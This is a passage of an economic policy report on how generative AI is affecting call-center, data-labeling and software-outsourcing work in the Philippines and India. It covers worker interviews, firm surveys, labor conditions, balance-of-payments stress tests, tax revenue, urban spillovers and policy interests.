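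Records of actual hiring would be better. The Philippine Social Security System collects contributions for private-sector employees, so the government could count how many people under 25 start work at call-center companies each month without collecting new data from them. India's provident fund, the compulsory retirement scheme for formal workers, already publishes monthly figures by age group. Neither source includes the tasks new employees do, so researchers would have to match employers to the services they sell, but they could then repeat the American payroll study in the countries that export these services.

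The most direct measure is the hours a contract takes, together with the number of queries it covers and its price. If a bank's contract covered a million queries in each of two years but took 20 percent fewer hours in the second, the tools saved a fifth of the labor. Tracking prices and volumes would also give the pass-through and demand elasticity that the headcount formula needs. Outsourcers already record these figures for invoicing but treat them as trade secrets. IBPAP or Nasscom could collect them from members in confidence and publish only averages, as trade associations often do with pay.

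## Interviews and surveys of workers and firms

Outsourcers keep their contract prices secret, but freelancers negotiate their own and can describe how those prices have changed. In the summer of 2025, Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshis who sell design, software and marketing work through online platforms such as Upwork (*Using the Tool That Replaces You*, 2026). Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 reported both.

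Eleven of the 16 who saw AI replacing people thought it would hurt beginners, people doing basic tasks such as simple logos, or people in other fields, but not themselves. One web developer said AI was very bad for designers and writers but that demand for web work was still high.

Some also described falling prices. A student said freelancers he knew once had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but people now did it for $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, and then AI and websites that offer ready-made templates. Another freelancer said clients justified low offers by telling her, "I can do this with AI, too." Clients can use this argument to get a lower price even if they don't use AI or are wrong about what it can do.

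Hasan calls this the "adoption bind". In an invented example, a logo sells for $5 and takes two hours, so a designer earns $2.50 an hour. AI cuts the time to half an hour, and the first designer to use it earns $10 an hour. Once everyone has it, competition pushes the price down to $2. A designer with the tool then earns $4 an hour and one without it earns $1, so designers can't afford to give it up. But a designer who used to make $200 a month from 40 logos now has to sell 100 to make the same amount. She is better off only if clients want many more logos, which is the demand elasticity problem again.

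The interviews suggest how prices might fall, but they don't measure how often this happens. Only three participants described pressure on prices directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered what they charged. Hasan found participants through personal contacts and Facebook groups, and 25 of the 30 were students. He presents the bind as a proposition for others to test with price data.

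Call-center agents don't negotiate with clients, so a price cut reaches them indirectly, as a higher target or a smaller team.

### What employers say

World Bank staff interviewed representatives of 40 exporting firms, 20 workers, and 15 officials and other people in the Philippines and Uzbekistan. The Philippine firms had about 46,000 employees, or 2.5 percent of the industry's workforce. In *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?* (Bjurman Bergman and Wang, 2025), most firms and workers describe AI as a helper, and few see it as a rival.

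Many call centers sort agents into three levels: basic service such as password resets, specialist support, and sensitive work such as fraud prevention. Some companies told Bjurman Bergman and Wang that they planned to cut up to 10 percent of jobs at the basic level in 2025. Some expected AI to take over up to half of the simple tasks and calls within three years.

The remaining calls will be harder, and the industry already hires only about 15 percent of applicants. Some of the people it now hires for simple calls may lack the basic education to move up. A director of a Philippine conglomerate said employers have little reason to train them, because competitors recruit agents as soon as they improve. He wanted the government to pay for training, which would also save money for companies like his.

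IBPAP helped arrange the World Bank's data collection, so firms on good terms with it may be overrepresented. Its influence is stronger in *AI in the Philippine Information Technology and Business Process Management Sector* (U, Agner and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Asian Productivity Organization, an intergovernmental body. It concluded from interviews and earlier research that AI would displace some workers in the near term, but not many. Of the ten people thanked in the study for sharing their views, three held posts at IBPAP and none appears to be an agent.

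In October 2024, IBPAP reported that AI had reduced headcount at 8 percent of the member firms that responded to its survey and increased it at 13 percent, according to the Philippine News Agency's *AI cuts jobs in 8% of ITBPM firms; upskilling to stop shedding* (2024). Another 29 percent said AI had not changed their workforce structure. The rest reported changes in the jobs they needed to fill or a need for retraining.

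These are shares of firms, so they are a poor guide to the number of jobs. If eight large firms each cut 1,000 jobs and 13 small ones each added 100, the industry would lose 6,700 jobs even though more firms grew than shrank.

A later study by the Philippine labor department found that 6 percent of firms had cut staff because of AI, according to PIDS, a government research institute. This doesn't mean that cuts have become rarer since 2024, because the department also looked at banks and manufacturers. Most firms may not use AI enough to cut many jobs. In the call-center association's survey, just over half of firms put themselves at a "moderate" stage of adoption, according to The Manila Times (2026).

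### What workers say

Sprout Solutions' *The State of HR 2026 Report* (2026) covers 3,516 employees in 13 industries in the Philippines. Of these, 78 percent used AI in their daily work, but only 35 percent said their employer offered AI training for their particular job. Heavier users reported faster work and less stress, though this may be partly because people who find a tool helpful tend to use it more. Sprout sells human resources software, and its figures aren't specific to outsourcing.

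Outsourcing workers give mixed accounts of AI. For *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next*, Guanzon (2026) interviewed Paul Catacutan Aquino, who answers customers by email and chat in Davao. He uses AI to draft replies and summarize information and calls it "a big help", but thinks many people could lose their jobs if companies keep handing tasks to it. In Davao Today's *AI agents to wipe out call center industry*, a trainer in the industry said she was teaching herself Excel formulas because she felt she had to compete with AI.

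Workers and managers disagree most clearly about workload. Firms told Bjurman Bergman and Wang that call-summarizing software saved 30 to 60 seconds per call. But an agent quoted in BusinessWorld's *Reluctance to integrate AI leaves BPO workers even more vulnerable* said management still wanted agents to write their own notes because the summarizer wasn't good enough yet. In the labor department's study, some employees felt AI had added to their work because they had to check its output for errors. These complaints may fade as the software improves, but companies will then have less need for people to check it.

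When AI saves workers time, the company can respond by allowing less time for each task. Davao Today reports that agents now have 170 seconds for tasks that used to allow 200, a 15 percent cut. The chat assistant in the technical support study shortened chats by about 8.5 percent. If the software in Davao saves no more than that, agents have to work faster to make up the difference. The two kinds of work may differ, though, and the article doesn't name the company or the task.

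The BPO Industry Employees Network (BIEN), a workers' group, says AI has also made monitoring stricter. John Kyle Enero, one of its vice presidents, told Guanzon that software now scores agents as pass or fail, which adds pressure and can affect their bonuses. He also said that agents who take extra training get higher targets but not higher pay. Pay in Philippine call centers rose 3 to 5 percent in 2025, but that figure doesn't show whether trained agents did better than others.

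Some people have lost their jobs after helping to improve the AI software. People Matters' *Generative AI puts Philippines BPO jobs under pressure* describes Lisa, a content writer who edited AI-written text so that the system would learn the company's style. Her employer laid her off a month before she was due to become a permanent employee. "We trained the AI that displaced us," she said. Another writer, Mary, also lost her job, after spending more time on editing and fact-checking because the AI's text was often wrong.

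Researchers have published much less about how Indian call-center and software workers see AI, though India's industry employs about three times as many people.

### Job losses that the totals can miss

The industry's count of call-center and business-process jobs rose by about 60,000 in 2025, the year firms had planned to cut their simplest jobs. Either some firms didn't make the cuts, or new contracts added more jobs than the cuts removed. Bjurman Bergman and Wang published before the 2025 figures came out, so they could not check the firms' plans against them.

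BIEN offers another explanation. Companies can put employees on "floating status", which keeps them on the payroll without work or pay. Enero says BIEN has documented plans to introduce AI that led to such temporary layoffs. An association that adds up its members' payrolls could count these workers as employed, so its total could hold steady for months after their pay stopped. It is unclear whether IBPAP counts them.

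Even so, the cases BIEN describes are far too few to reverse the industry's growth. BIEN's president, Mylene Cabalona, told Davao Today that companies had used software to replace employees who reviewed calls, and that hundreds of these employees had moved to other jobs, gone on floating status or left. A thousand lost jobs would be about 0.06 percent of the call-center and business-process workforce, so the union and the trade association could both be right.

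BIEN also hears from only a small part of the workforce, and probably more often from people in trouble. *Business process outsourcing in the Philippines* (Errighi, Bodwell and Khatiwada, 2016) described trade union activity in the sector as almost nonexistent, and People Matters reports that unions are still scarce. BIEN does learn of problems that an annual headcount can't show, such as unpaid weeks, tighter targets and the loss of a better job to software.

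Laid-off workers and unions can't easily tell whether AI caused a job cut. Paul Quintos, a professor at the University of the Philippines, told People Matters that some companies may blame AI for cuts they are making because business is weak, a practice he calls "AI washing". AI's role can also be missed when workers leave on their own and nobody replaces them, because those workers have no reason to blame AI.

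### Moving from calls to data work

Outsourcers that run call centers also sell data work (labeling training data, checking AI output and reviewing online content). A call-center agent could therefore move into data work without changing employers. Members of the African Content Moderators Union told researchers that companies hire "customer service representatives" who also label data and review content. A count of call-center jobs may therefore include data work, and a shift from one to the other might not show up in the count.

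*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026), which five of the union's members coauthored, identifies 17 firms with operations in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mainly for North American and European clients. It draws on company websites and the members' own knowledge, and does not show how many people the business employs.

The union also sent a questionnaire to its contacts, and 81 people replied. Nearly all of those who gave a location were in Kenya, and nearly all had worked as content moderators. Of the 58 who answered a question about pay, 47 earned $500 a month or less, compared with a Kenyan average of $590. (The paper's text gives 42, which leaves out the five people in the lowest pay band.) Of the 63 who described their contracts, 49 had no contract or one lasting a year or less. About 61 percent worked more than eight hours a day, though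 only 44 percent had contracts for days that long.

These figures probably make the work look worse than it is on average, because the union recruited the respondents and 83 percent of them were unemployed. But short contracts, real-time monitoring and secrecy agreements also come up in *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German development agency GIZ that draws on consultations about South Asia, Southeast Asia and Africa. A policy brief by Rani, Gobel and Dhir (2024), which uses surveys of data workers in India and Kenya, describes precarious conditions on online platforms and in outsourcing companies.

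Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (*The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, 2025) surveyed people who do data work for online platforms, are paid by the task and have no employer.

| Platform data workers | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 220 | 477 | 214 |
| Women | 30% | 64% | 36% |
| University degree | 41% | 43% | 63% |
| Data work is the main income | 31% | 34% | 75% |
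| Average monthly earnings from it | $83 | $112 | $70 |

People's reasons for doing this work vary by country. In Argentina, where inflation had cut real wages, the workers were mostly young men earning extra dollars, often to save. In Brazil, the work attracted women who had children and no other paid work. In Venezuela, where the average wage was $138 a month, engineers and other graduates lived on it. Some earned as little as 50 cents for solving 1,000 of the picture puzzles that websites use to block bots.

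Brazilian respondents worked about 15.5 hours a week and earned roughly $1.70 an hour. At that rate, full-time work would pay about $290 a month, near the bottom of the pay range for the entry-level Philippine call-center jobs in the hiring experiment. But the platforms offer too few tasks for most people to work full time, and a call-center job pays a regular salary.

Tubaro and colleagues found little sign that data work led to better jobs. Workers rarely used their degrees in the work, and the Venezuelans saw no career in it. In the African survey, 43 of 63 respondents complained of limited chances to advance. But a survey of people still on a platform misses those who have moved on to better jobs. The Latin American data also date from 2020 to 2023, and AI developers may now need more skilled workers.

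Checking AI output inside an established outsourcing business looks more promising. Philippine medical coding firms turn doctors' notes into the billing codes that American insurers require, and software now does part of this work. Firms told Bjurman Bergman and Wang that their experienced coders could become quality checkers because they know what correct coding looks like. AI made fewer mistakes than people, but its mistakes cost more. In one case it failed to code procedures as critical care, so the insurer paid less.

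Firms said that the software needed a lot of checking at first, but that after six months people checked only 5 percent of tasks. Even if each check took as long as coding the record by hand, the same records would then need a twentieth of the staff. The software still fails on many complicated hospital stays, which is probably why some firms expected to cut only about 15 percent of their staff in 2025, and fewer if they won new clients. Some had also reduced their hiring and training of new graduates, who would normally become experienced coders.

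## Foreign exchange, remittances and tax revenue at risk

When an American insurer needs fewer coders in Manila, it sends fewer dollars there. The Philippines spends those dollars on imported oil, food and machinery, so losing them would affect the exchange rate. The lost salaries would also reduce tax revenue.

### How the two countries pay for imports

The current account has four parts: trade in goods, trade in services, primary income and secondary income. Primary income is mostly returns on investments, plus the pay of people who work abroad for less than a year. Secondary income is mostly remittances. A country with a current account deficit has to attract foreign capital or draw on its reserves, the foreign assets that its central bank holds.

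India and the Philippines import far more goods than they export, and rely on service exports and remittances to cover most of the difference. The Philippine figures below come from the central bank's accounts, as reported by the Daily Guardian. The Indian figures combine two quarters from IANS's *India's current account deficit holds steady at 0.5 per cent of GDP* (2026) and *India's CAD dips to 2 per cent of GDP in July-September quarter* (2026).

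| Billions of US dollars | Philippines, 2025 | India, April–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | −66.7 | −174.7 |
| Services | +13.2 | +105.5 |
| Primary income | +4.5 | −32.2 |
| Remittances and other transfers | +32.7 | +82.2 |
| Transfers out and revisions | included above | −6.2 |
| Current account | −16.3 | −25.4 |
| Share of GDP | −3.3% | −1.4% |

Office work brought the Philippines $33.5 billion, and without it the country would have had a services deficit of about $20 billion instead of a surplus. Filipinos abroad sent $35.6 billion in cash through banks. The central bank counts $30.8 billion of remittances as transfers from people who live abroad long term. Most of the rest is the pay of people on shorter contracts, such as seafarers, and counts as primary income.

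Foreign capital covered only part of the Philippine current-account deficit in 2025. Net inflows were $10.9 billion, and the overall balance of payments had a deficit of $5.7 billion. Reserves still rose from $106.3 billion to $110.8 billion, partly because the central bank's gold and other assets gained value, so the increase was not a sign that the country was earning enough dollars.

India's current account deficit was only $25.2 billion, or 0.6 percent of GDP, in FY26, according to Free Press Journal's *India Records USD 7.1 Billion Current Account Surplus In Q4 FY26* (2026). It has since grown because war in the Middle East raised the cost of imports. Net services receipts rose by $6.7 billion and remittances by $10.8 billion compared with the same six months of 2025, so remittances did more than software and other services to limit the deficit.

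### Why industry revenue exceeds recorded receipts

IBPAP's figure of $40.3 billion for the Philippine industry in 2025 is $6.8 billion more than the central bank's estimate of export receipts, probably for several reasons. If IBPAP adds up companies' sales, it might count the part of clients' payments that outsourcers keep abroad. The revenue of in-house centers depends on the price the parent company sets for their work. The industry also sells some services to Philippine customers, which are not exports, and the central bank may record animation or game income under other headings.

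Writers often mix industry revenue, which better measures the size of the business, with the receipts recorded by the central bank, which better measure the dollars the country can spend. AMRO uses industry revenue of $38 billion to put the industry at 8.2 percent of GDP in 2024. But its figure of 64 percent of services exports must be based on the central bank's $32 billion, because $38 billion would have been 75 percent. For 2025, industry revenue comes to about 8.2 percent of GDP and recorded receipts to 6.8 percent.

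### How much of each dollar stays

Some of the dollars that reach the Philippines leave again to pay for computers, software and the profits of foreign owners. Economists estimate the part spent on imports with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. If A is the table of purchases per dollar of output and f is sales to final customers, including exports, then total output is x = Ax + f, which gives x = (I − A)⁻¹f. Multiplying (I − A)⁻¹ by each industry's value added (its wages and profits) per dollar of output gives the value-added multiplier, the income that one more dollar of final sales creates across the economy. Using each industry's imports per dollar of output instead gives the import multiplier.

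In a hypothetical example, a Philippine call center earns a dollar from abroad. It spends 60 cents on wages and profit, 10 cents on imports and 30 cents on local rent and power. Of those 30 cents, the landlord and the power company keep 21 cents as wages and profit and spend 9 cents on imports. In total, the dollar creates 81 cents of Philippine income and 19 cents of imports. If 10 cents of the call center's profit goes to a foreign parent, 71 cents stays in the country and 29 cents leaves.

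AMRO applied the method to the Asian Development Bank's Philippine tables for 2000 and 2007 to 2022. It found that IT-BPM creates more domestic income per dollar than manufacturing or tourism and uses fewer imports. The import content of IT-BPM has fallen, while the import content of manufacturing and tourism has risen since 2011. IT-BPM firms buy more from local suppliers than they used to, so a fall in exports would hurt those suppliers more.

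AMRO's results for IT-BPM use the category "other business activities," which also includes firms that serve Philippine customers. Value added includes profit that goes to foreign owners, so the multiplier overstates what the country keeps. The method also assumes that each industry keeps buying the same mix of inputs, but an outsourcer that replaced agents with foreign software would import much more per dollar of sales. The simple multipliers leave out the effect of workers spending their wages.

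### A 20 percent fall in revenue

As an illustrative stress test, suppose Philippine industry revenue, rounded to $40 billion, falls by a fifth, or $8 billion. This is much worse than IBPAP's downside case, in which revenue in 2028 is still above its 2025 level. If 30 percent of the lost money would have left the country anyway as imports and profits, the net loss is $5.6 billion. That would raise the current-account deficit from $16.3 billion to $21.9 billion, or from 3.3 to about 4.4 percent of GDP.

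The result depends on assumptions that nobody can pin down, so it helps to change them one at a time.

| Assumption | Net loss, billions of dollars | Deficit, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue falls 20%, and 30% would have left anyway | 5.6 | 4.4% |
| Revenue falls 10% | 2.8 | 3.9% |
| Revenue falls 40% | 11.2 | 5.6% |
| Only 10% would have left anyway | 7.2 | 4.8% |
| 50% would have left anyway | 4.0 | 4.1% |
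| The fall applies to recorded receipts of $33.5 billion | 4.7 | 4.2% |
| Revenue holds, but 10% of it now buys foreign AI software instead of local labor | 4.0 | 4.1% |
| Revenue falls 20% and remittances fall 5% | 7.4 | 4.8% |

The size of the fall in revenue matters most. The row on foreign software also matters because export statistics would not show the loss. Outsourcers would report the same sales, and the loss would appear as higher imports of services, mixed in with everything else Filipinos buy from foreign technology companies.

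The first-round figures probably overstate the eventual deficit, because workers who lose their jobs buy fewer imports, such as phones and fuel. If the people who lose the $5.6 billion cut their spending on imports by 25 cents for each dollar lost, the deficit settles at about 4.2 percent of GDP.

A deficit of 4.4 percent of GDP would be large, but the Philippines ran one of 4.0 percent in 2024. Its balance has worsened over the longer term, from an average surplus of 3 percent of GDP between 2010 and 2015, according to the OECD, to deficits of about 3 percent since 2022. A 20 percent fall spread evenly over five years is about 4.4 percent a year, which would give the exchange rate and other exports time to adjust. They would have much less time if a few large banks and telecom companies automated their call centers in the same year.

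Other exports could replace some of the dollars. Electronics exports rose by $4.2 billion in 2025, and the central bank attributes part of the demand to components used in AI. But assuming 40 cents of each dollar of electronics exports stays in the country, those exports would have to grow by $14 billion, or more than half, to make up for $5.6 billion of lost outsourcing income. AI also increases spending on imports. Imports of telecom equipment and electrical machinery rose by $3.1 billion in 2025, partly to build data centers and networks.

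### The peso, interest rates and reserves

An outsourcer with fewer people to pay sells fewer dollars for pesos, while importers of oil and rice want as many dollars as before. The peso falls until imports shrink, other exports grow or foreign investors bring in more money.

How far the peso falls depends on how strongly trade responds. The Philippines imported $168 billion of goods and services in 2025. If a 10 percent rise in the price of a dollar cut those imports by 3 percent, it would save about $5 billion a year. At that rate, the dollar would have to rise about 11 percent to close a $5.6 billion gap through imports alone. The rise would be smaller if exports or foreign investment also increased, and panic could make it larger for a while.

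The Philippines had a fall of about that size in 2026 for a different reason. In March the central bank expected the current-account deficit to narrow to $15.3 billion for the year, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines’ current account gap narrows to USD 16.3B in 2025* (2026). But higher energy prices pushed up the import bill, and the deficit reached $15.4 billion in the first half alone, according to 菲律宾商报's *菲律賓上半年經常賬戶赤字擴大至154億美元* (2026). By early November a dollar cost 9.3 percent more pesos than when the war began on February 28.

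Reserves have also fallen, from $113.3 billion in February to $97.4 billion in October, their lowest in four years (Magsaysay, 2026, *Philippine reserves fall to four-year low of $97.4 billion*). The central bank had sold dollars, the government had withdrawn some to pay foreign debts, and the price of gold had dropped. The $15.9 billion decline in eight months is nearly three times the yearly loss in the stress test, so the Philippines could survive that shock if it came alone, but the shock would be more dangerous if something else had already depleted reserves.

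The remaining reserves cover 6.1 months of imports and other foreign payments, compared with a common rule of thumb of three months. If the central bank made up the whole $5.6 billion from reserves every year for five years, they would cover about 4.3 months. That would be unwise, though, because reserves are meant for temporary shortages. If AI had permanently reduced the demand for agents, the same gap would remain when the country stopped spending its reserves.

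The central bank also defends the peso by raising interest rates. It raised its policy rate by half a percentage point to 5.50 percent in October, as the peso headed for its 31st record low of the year, according to Xinhua's *Philippine pesos fall further* (2026). This was the fourth increase in a row, and the bank forecast inflation of 6.0 percent in 2027, according to Interaksyon's *BSP delivers larger-than-expected 50 bps hike to combat inflation* (2026). Higher rates slow inflation and encourage investors to hold pesos, but they make mortgages and business loans more expensive. AMRO expects the economy to grow only 3.4 percent in 2026, down from 4.4 percent in 2025.

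The central bank would have more freedom to cut rates after a fall in outsourcing than during the oil shock, provided the peso did not fall so fast that imports became much more expensive. Expensive oil raises prices directly, while layoffs reduce spending and so hold down domestic prices.

A weaker peso also makes Filipino workers cheaper for foreign clients, but this helps them compete more with workers in other countries than with software. If 70 percent of the outsourcer's costs are in pesos and a dollar buys 10 percent more of them, the price of the billing query in the earlier example falls from $2.00 to about $1.87. Software would then have to charge less than about $1.90, rather than $2.00, to undercut the agent, and at 99 cents it still does so easily. The 13-cent price cut could decide a contract against an Indian competitor, unless the rupee has fallen too.

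### The same shock in India

India's recorded software services receipts were $203.7 billion in FY26, so a 20 percent fall would cost it $40.7 billion. If 30 percent of that money would have left the country anyway, the net loss is $28.5 billion. That would more than double the FY26 current-account deficit, to about 1.3 percent of GDP. India's loss is five times as large as the Philippines' in dollars but smaller relative to its economy.

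The 30 percent share of revenue assumed to leave the country is probably too high for India, because Indian shareholders own much of the industry. If the share is only 15 percent, the net loss would be nearly $35 billion. Because India keeps more of the revenue, it would lose more if the work disappeared.

India also has more protection for now. Its reserves rose by $66.8 billion between April and September 2026, excluding valuation changes, mainly because Indians living abroad added a net $125.6 billion to their deposits in Indian banks. But the banks owe this money to the depositors, who can withdraw it, whereas export receipts and remittances don't have to be repaid.

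### When remittances would cushion the shock

Remittances often rise when families at home need help. A Filipino nurse in London whose brother loses his call-center job may send him money, and each pound buys more pesos when the peso is weaker. Michael Ricafort, the chief economist of the Philippine bank RCBC, expects the strong dollar and high inflation in the Philippines to encourage remittances, according to Magsaysay (2026), in *OFW remittances reach $3.2 billion as holiday season nears*.

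Cash remittances would have to rise by 16 percent to replace the $5.6 billion lost in one year of the stress test. According to AMRO, they have grown by only about 3 percent a year since 2022. At that rate the increase would take about five years, and the country already counts on that growth to pay for rising imports. Extra remittances wouldn't necessarily reach the households that lost income, since many agents have no relative abroad. Laid-off agents could go abroad to work, but arranging a visa, a foreign license or a recruiter's fee can take months or years.

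Remittances help most when the trouble is limited to one industry, because they also fall when the countries where migrants work are in recession. The United States accounted for 39.7 percent of Philippine cash remittances in 2025, according to Asian Journal's *Philippine cash remittances hit record $35.634 billion in 2025*, and North America buys most of what the outsourcing industry sells. An American recession could therefore reduce both remittances and outsourcing revenue. The central bank warns that the American share is overstated because it attributes money to the country where the sending bank is located. A transfer from Dubai through a bank in New York can count as American, so the overlap is smaller than it appears, but hard to measure.

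Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar sent 14.1 percent of the Philippines' cash remittances, or about $5 billion. If the war cut that by a quarter for a year, the Philippines would lose about $1.3 billion. The war has had little visible effect so far. Cash remittances rose 2.3 percent in the first nine months of 2026, a percentage point less than in 2025, and September's growth was the fastest since January. India is more exposed, since the Gulf states supplied 38 percent of its remittances in FY24, according to the Reserve Bank's survey. But India's remittances grew 15 percent in the six months after the war began. Migrants may have sent savings home because they were worried, in which case some of that growth won't last.

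The American tax on money transfers is a much smaller threat. Since January 2026 the United States has charged 1 percent on transfers paid for with cash, money orders or cashier's checks, while transfers from American bank accounts and cards are exempt. Even if the tax applied to every dollar recorded as coming from the United States, it would cost about $140 million a year, or 0.4 percent of Philippine remittances. An earlier version of the bill set the rate at 5 percent and covered far more transfers, so a future Congress could pass a more damaging tax.

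AI may also affect migrants' own jobs, and this is where India and the Philippines differ most. Many Filipinos abroad are nurses, domestic workers, builders and seafarers. Sea-based workers alone sent a fifth of the December 2025 total. Software can do little of this work, so Philippine remittances should hold up fairly well even if AI hurts call centers. Indians in the Gulf often do similar manual work, but the United States supplied 28 percent of India's remittances in FY24, and many Indians there are software engineers. If American companies hire fewer engineers because of AI, India could lose both remittances and software exports. Raymond and Dillon's study of GitHub's coding assistant, which found less technical hiring among multinational firms, is an early sign of this.

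### What outsourcers and their workers pay in tax

Both countries have taxed this industry lightly to attract it, and neither charges value-added tax on exported services. In the Philippines, most outsourcers operate in buildings or districts that the Philippine Economic Zone Authority (PEZA) has approved for tax breaks. In 2024, 71 percent of PEZA's 427 zones were IT parks and centers, according to AMRO.

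A registered exporter in the Philippines typically pays no income tax for four to seven years. For the next ten, it can pay either 5 percent of gross income (revenue minus the direct costs of the service) in place of nearly all other national and local taxes, or 20 percent of net profit after generous deductions. Ordinary companies pay 25 percent. A 2024 law, CREATE MORE, lets registered outsourcers keep these benefits while up to half of their staff work from home.

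The government therefore gets much of its revenue from the industry through the people who work in it. The table shows the estimated annual cost to the government of each lost job. The estimate uses 2025 tax and contribution rates and assumes that gross income is a quarter of the average revenue of 1.16 million pesos per worker. It also assumes that workers spend 90 percent of take-home pay, half of it on goods subject to the 12 percent value-added tax.

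| Pesos per job per year | Beginner on 20,000 a month | Average worker on 440,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax on wages | 0 | 18,500 |
| Value-added tax on spending | 11,600 | 18,700 |
| Company tax at 5% of gross income | 14,500 | 14,500 |
| Pension, health and housing contributions | 52,800 | 86,000 |

For the average worker, taxes on wages and spending bring in about two and a half times as much as company tax. An outsourcer still in its tax holiday pays no company tax. A beginner on 20,000 pesos a month earns too little to pay income tax, so the budget would lose less if AI removed entry-level jobs first. Contributions to public insurance funds are the largest item, but the funds' net loss would be smaller than the lost contributions because they would later owe those workers smaller pensions.

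If employment fell by the same 20 percent as revenue, 378,000 jobs would disappear. At the average worker's pay, the government would lose about 7 billion pesos in income tax, 7 billion in value-added tax and 5.5 billion in company tax. The total of just under 20 billion pesos, or $340 million, is about 0.4 percent of what the national government collects. The insurance funds would lose another 32 billion pesos in contributions.

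This count leaves out landlords, power companies, shops and everyone else who earns money from the industry. Taxes are roughly 14 percent of Philippine GDP, so if the country's income fell by the full $5.6 billion, tax revenue would drop by about 45 billion pesos, or 1 percent of government revenue. The effect on the budget is therefore likely to be modest on either estimate. The foreign-exchange loss is the more serious problem, partly because the government had already given up so much of the tax.

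The outcome for public finances is worse if outsourcers replace workers without losing revenue. The government would lose the taxes on the workers' wages and spending, and the exporters' profits, which might rise, are taxed at low rates. A company that pays tax of 5 percent on gross income can also deduct the direct costs of its software, so fees to a foreign supplier reduce the domestic tax base. A country can therefore keep its export industry and still lose much of the tax revenue the industry brought in.

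India collects more tax from its outsourcing companies, relative to their revenue, than the Philippines does. Its best-known tax break for new IT offices in special economic zones exempted all export profits for five years and half for the next five, but offices that opened after the 2020 deadline don't qualify. Most large companies now pay about 25 percent of their profit in tax. The five big Indian outsourcers have operating margins of 15 to 24 percent, so at that rate they would pay roughly 4 to 6 percent of revenue. That is three to five times the 1.25 percent that a Philippine outsourcer pays under the assumptions above.

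In-house centers in India pay a smaller share of their revenue in company tax than Indian outsourcers do, about 3.3 percent if they mark up their costs by 15 percent. If work moves from outsourcers to in-house centers, India could therefore collect less company tax even when its exports and employment stay the same.

How much income tax India loses depends heavily on the seniority of the jobs cut. Salaried workers who use the main tax schedule pay no income tax if they earn up to 1.275 million rupees a year, which is several times what the big outsourcers pay new graduates. Someone earning 2 million rupees pays about 192,000. If AI mostly reduces graduate hiring, India loses almost no income tax at first, but in ten years it will have fewer of the experienced engineers who do pay. If firms instead let go of testers and support staff in mid-career, as the head of TeamLease Digital described,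 India loses the tax immediately.

### Offices, housing and cities

The effects would be most visible where the industry works. If two shifts share some desks, with 1.5 workers per desk overall, and each desk takes up five square meters, the 378,000 lost jobs would empty about 1.3 million square meters of Philippine offices. The actual figure would be lower because working from home has already removed some desks.

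Manila recently had a comparable experience with online casinos that served foreign gamblers. At their peak, they occupied more than a million square meters of the city's offices, by property brokers' estimates. They began leaving during the pandemic, and the government banned them at the end of 2024. Their departure and home working left nearly a fifth of the capital's office space empty and sharply cut rents in the districts where the casinos had clustered. The losses fell mainly on landlords and nearby apartment owners, and the banking system remained stable.

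An outsourcing slump would also reach smaller cities, where a developer who loses one large tenant may have trouble finding another. Many agents rent rooms or small apartments near work, and some buy them with bank loans that they repay from night-shift wages. Restaurants, convenience stores and drivers work through the night to serve these agents. Developers could face falling rents on both the offices and the apartments they built for the industry.

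Suppose, as an invented example, that a city has 30,000 outsourcing workers and loses a fifth of those jobs. At the average take-home pay used in the tax estimates, 6,000 households lose about 2.3 billion pesos a year. If people spend half of their income with local businesses, and those businesses and their staff do the same, the city loses another 2.3 billion. Some workers will find other jobs, but probably at lower pay. City governments also lose part of their tax base, because under the zone authority's long-standing formula, two of the five percentage points of tax on gross income go to the city or municipality.

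AMRO's multipliers can't show this pattern, because they describe the country as a whole and leave out workers' spending. Cucio and Hennig call changes in the industry "macro-critical" because they could spill over to other parts of the economy, but don't estimate the size of these spillovers.

Indian cities are partly protected because multinationals' in-house centers need the same kinds of offices and engineers as the outsourcers. In Bengaluru or Hyderabad, a multinational could take over space that an outsourcer gave up, and the city might see little change. The risk is higher for the neighborhoods of hostels, cheap restaurants and coaching schools that grew around graduate hiring, because in-house centers tend to hire experienced people, who buy apartments in better areas.

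Indian states also depend on the industry indirectly. They can't tax wages beyond a small professional tax, which the constitution caps at 2,500 rupees a year, so they collect much of their revenue from the industry through their share of the goods and services tax and the stamp duty on property sales. If engineers worry about their jobs and put off buying homes, state revenue can fall before employment does.

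## Training programs at home and anti-offshoring bills abroad

A landlord in Cebu, a city treasurer and a laid-off agent all lose money when offshore work shrinks, but they want different things from the government. Companies have had the most influence on what the Philippines and India have done so far.

### Who wants what

Outsourcing firms want recruits trained by others, quick permits and freedom to automate. Their association in Manila, IBPAP, also complains about city governments. BusinessWorld reports that its chief operating officer, Celeste Ilagan, told reporters that foreign clients' head offices keep asking about the difficulty of dealing with these governments. The cities issue the permits and collect fees and local taxes, so they have their own reasons to keep some of the rules.

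Property developers and banks, which need tenants, have joined IBPAP, advisory firms and investment agencies in a coalition to attract companies from beyond the United States, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IBPAP forms coalition to seek new investors beyond US market* (2026). Unlike outsourcers, which can earn more with fewer agents if software does the work, landlords need people to occupy their offices.

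The Philippine finance department wants tax revenue and busy business districts. In 2022 a review board chaired by the finance secretary ordered outsourcers in the economic zones to bring staff back to the office or lose their tax breaks. Officials argued in part that nearby shops and restaurants depended on those workers. The industry objected, and within months the board let firms keep the breaks if they registered with a different agency. The 2024 law made part of that concession permanent by letting half of the staff work from home.

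Few workers belong to unions, which weakens their bargaining power. Worker groups want the Philippine Congress to pass a Magna Carta for BPO Workers, which they say would close the "floating status" loophole that lets employers suspend staff without pay for up to six months. Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* reports allegations that Wipro put about 400 people in Cebu on floating status and that TTEC, an American outsourcer, did the same to at least 1,500. Former TTEC employees told the labor department that they lost their jobs because Verizon had ended its contract. A ban on unpaid suspension would help such workers whether or not software caused their suspension.

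In late November, Ayeng (2026) reported in *BPO employees to halt work if AI threats not resolved* that workers were planning a "National Day to Disconnect". They want fair redeployment and protection from displacement by AI. A stoppage could hurt outsourcers quickly because customers notice at once when nobody answers, but it might also give clients another reason to automate.

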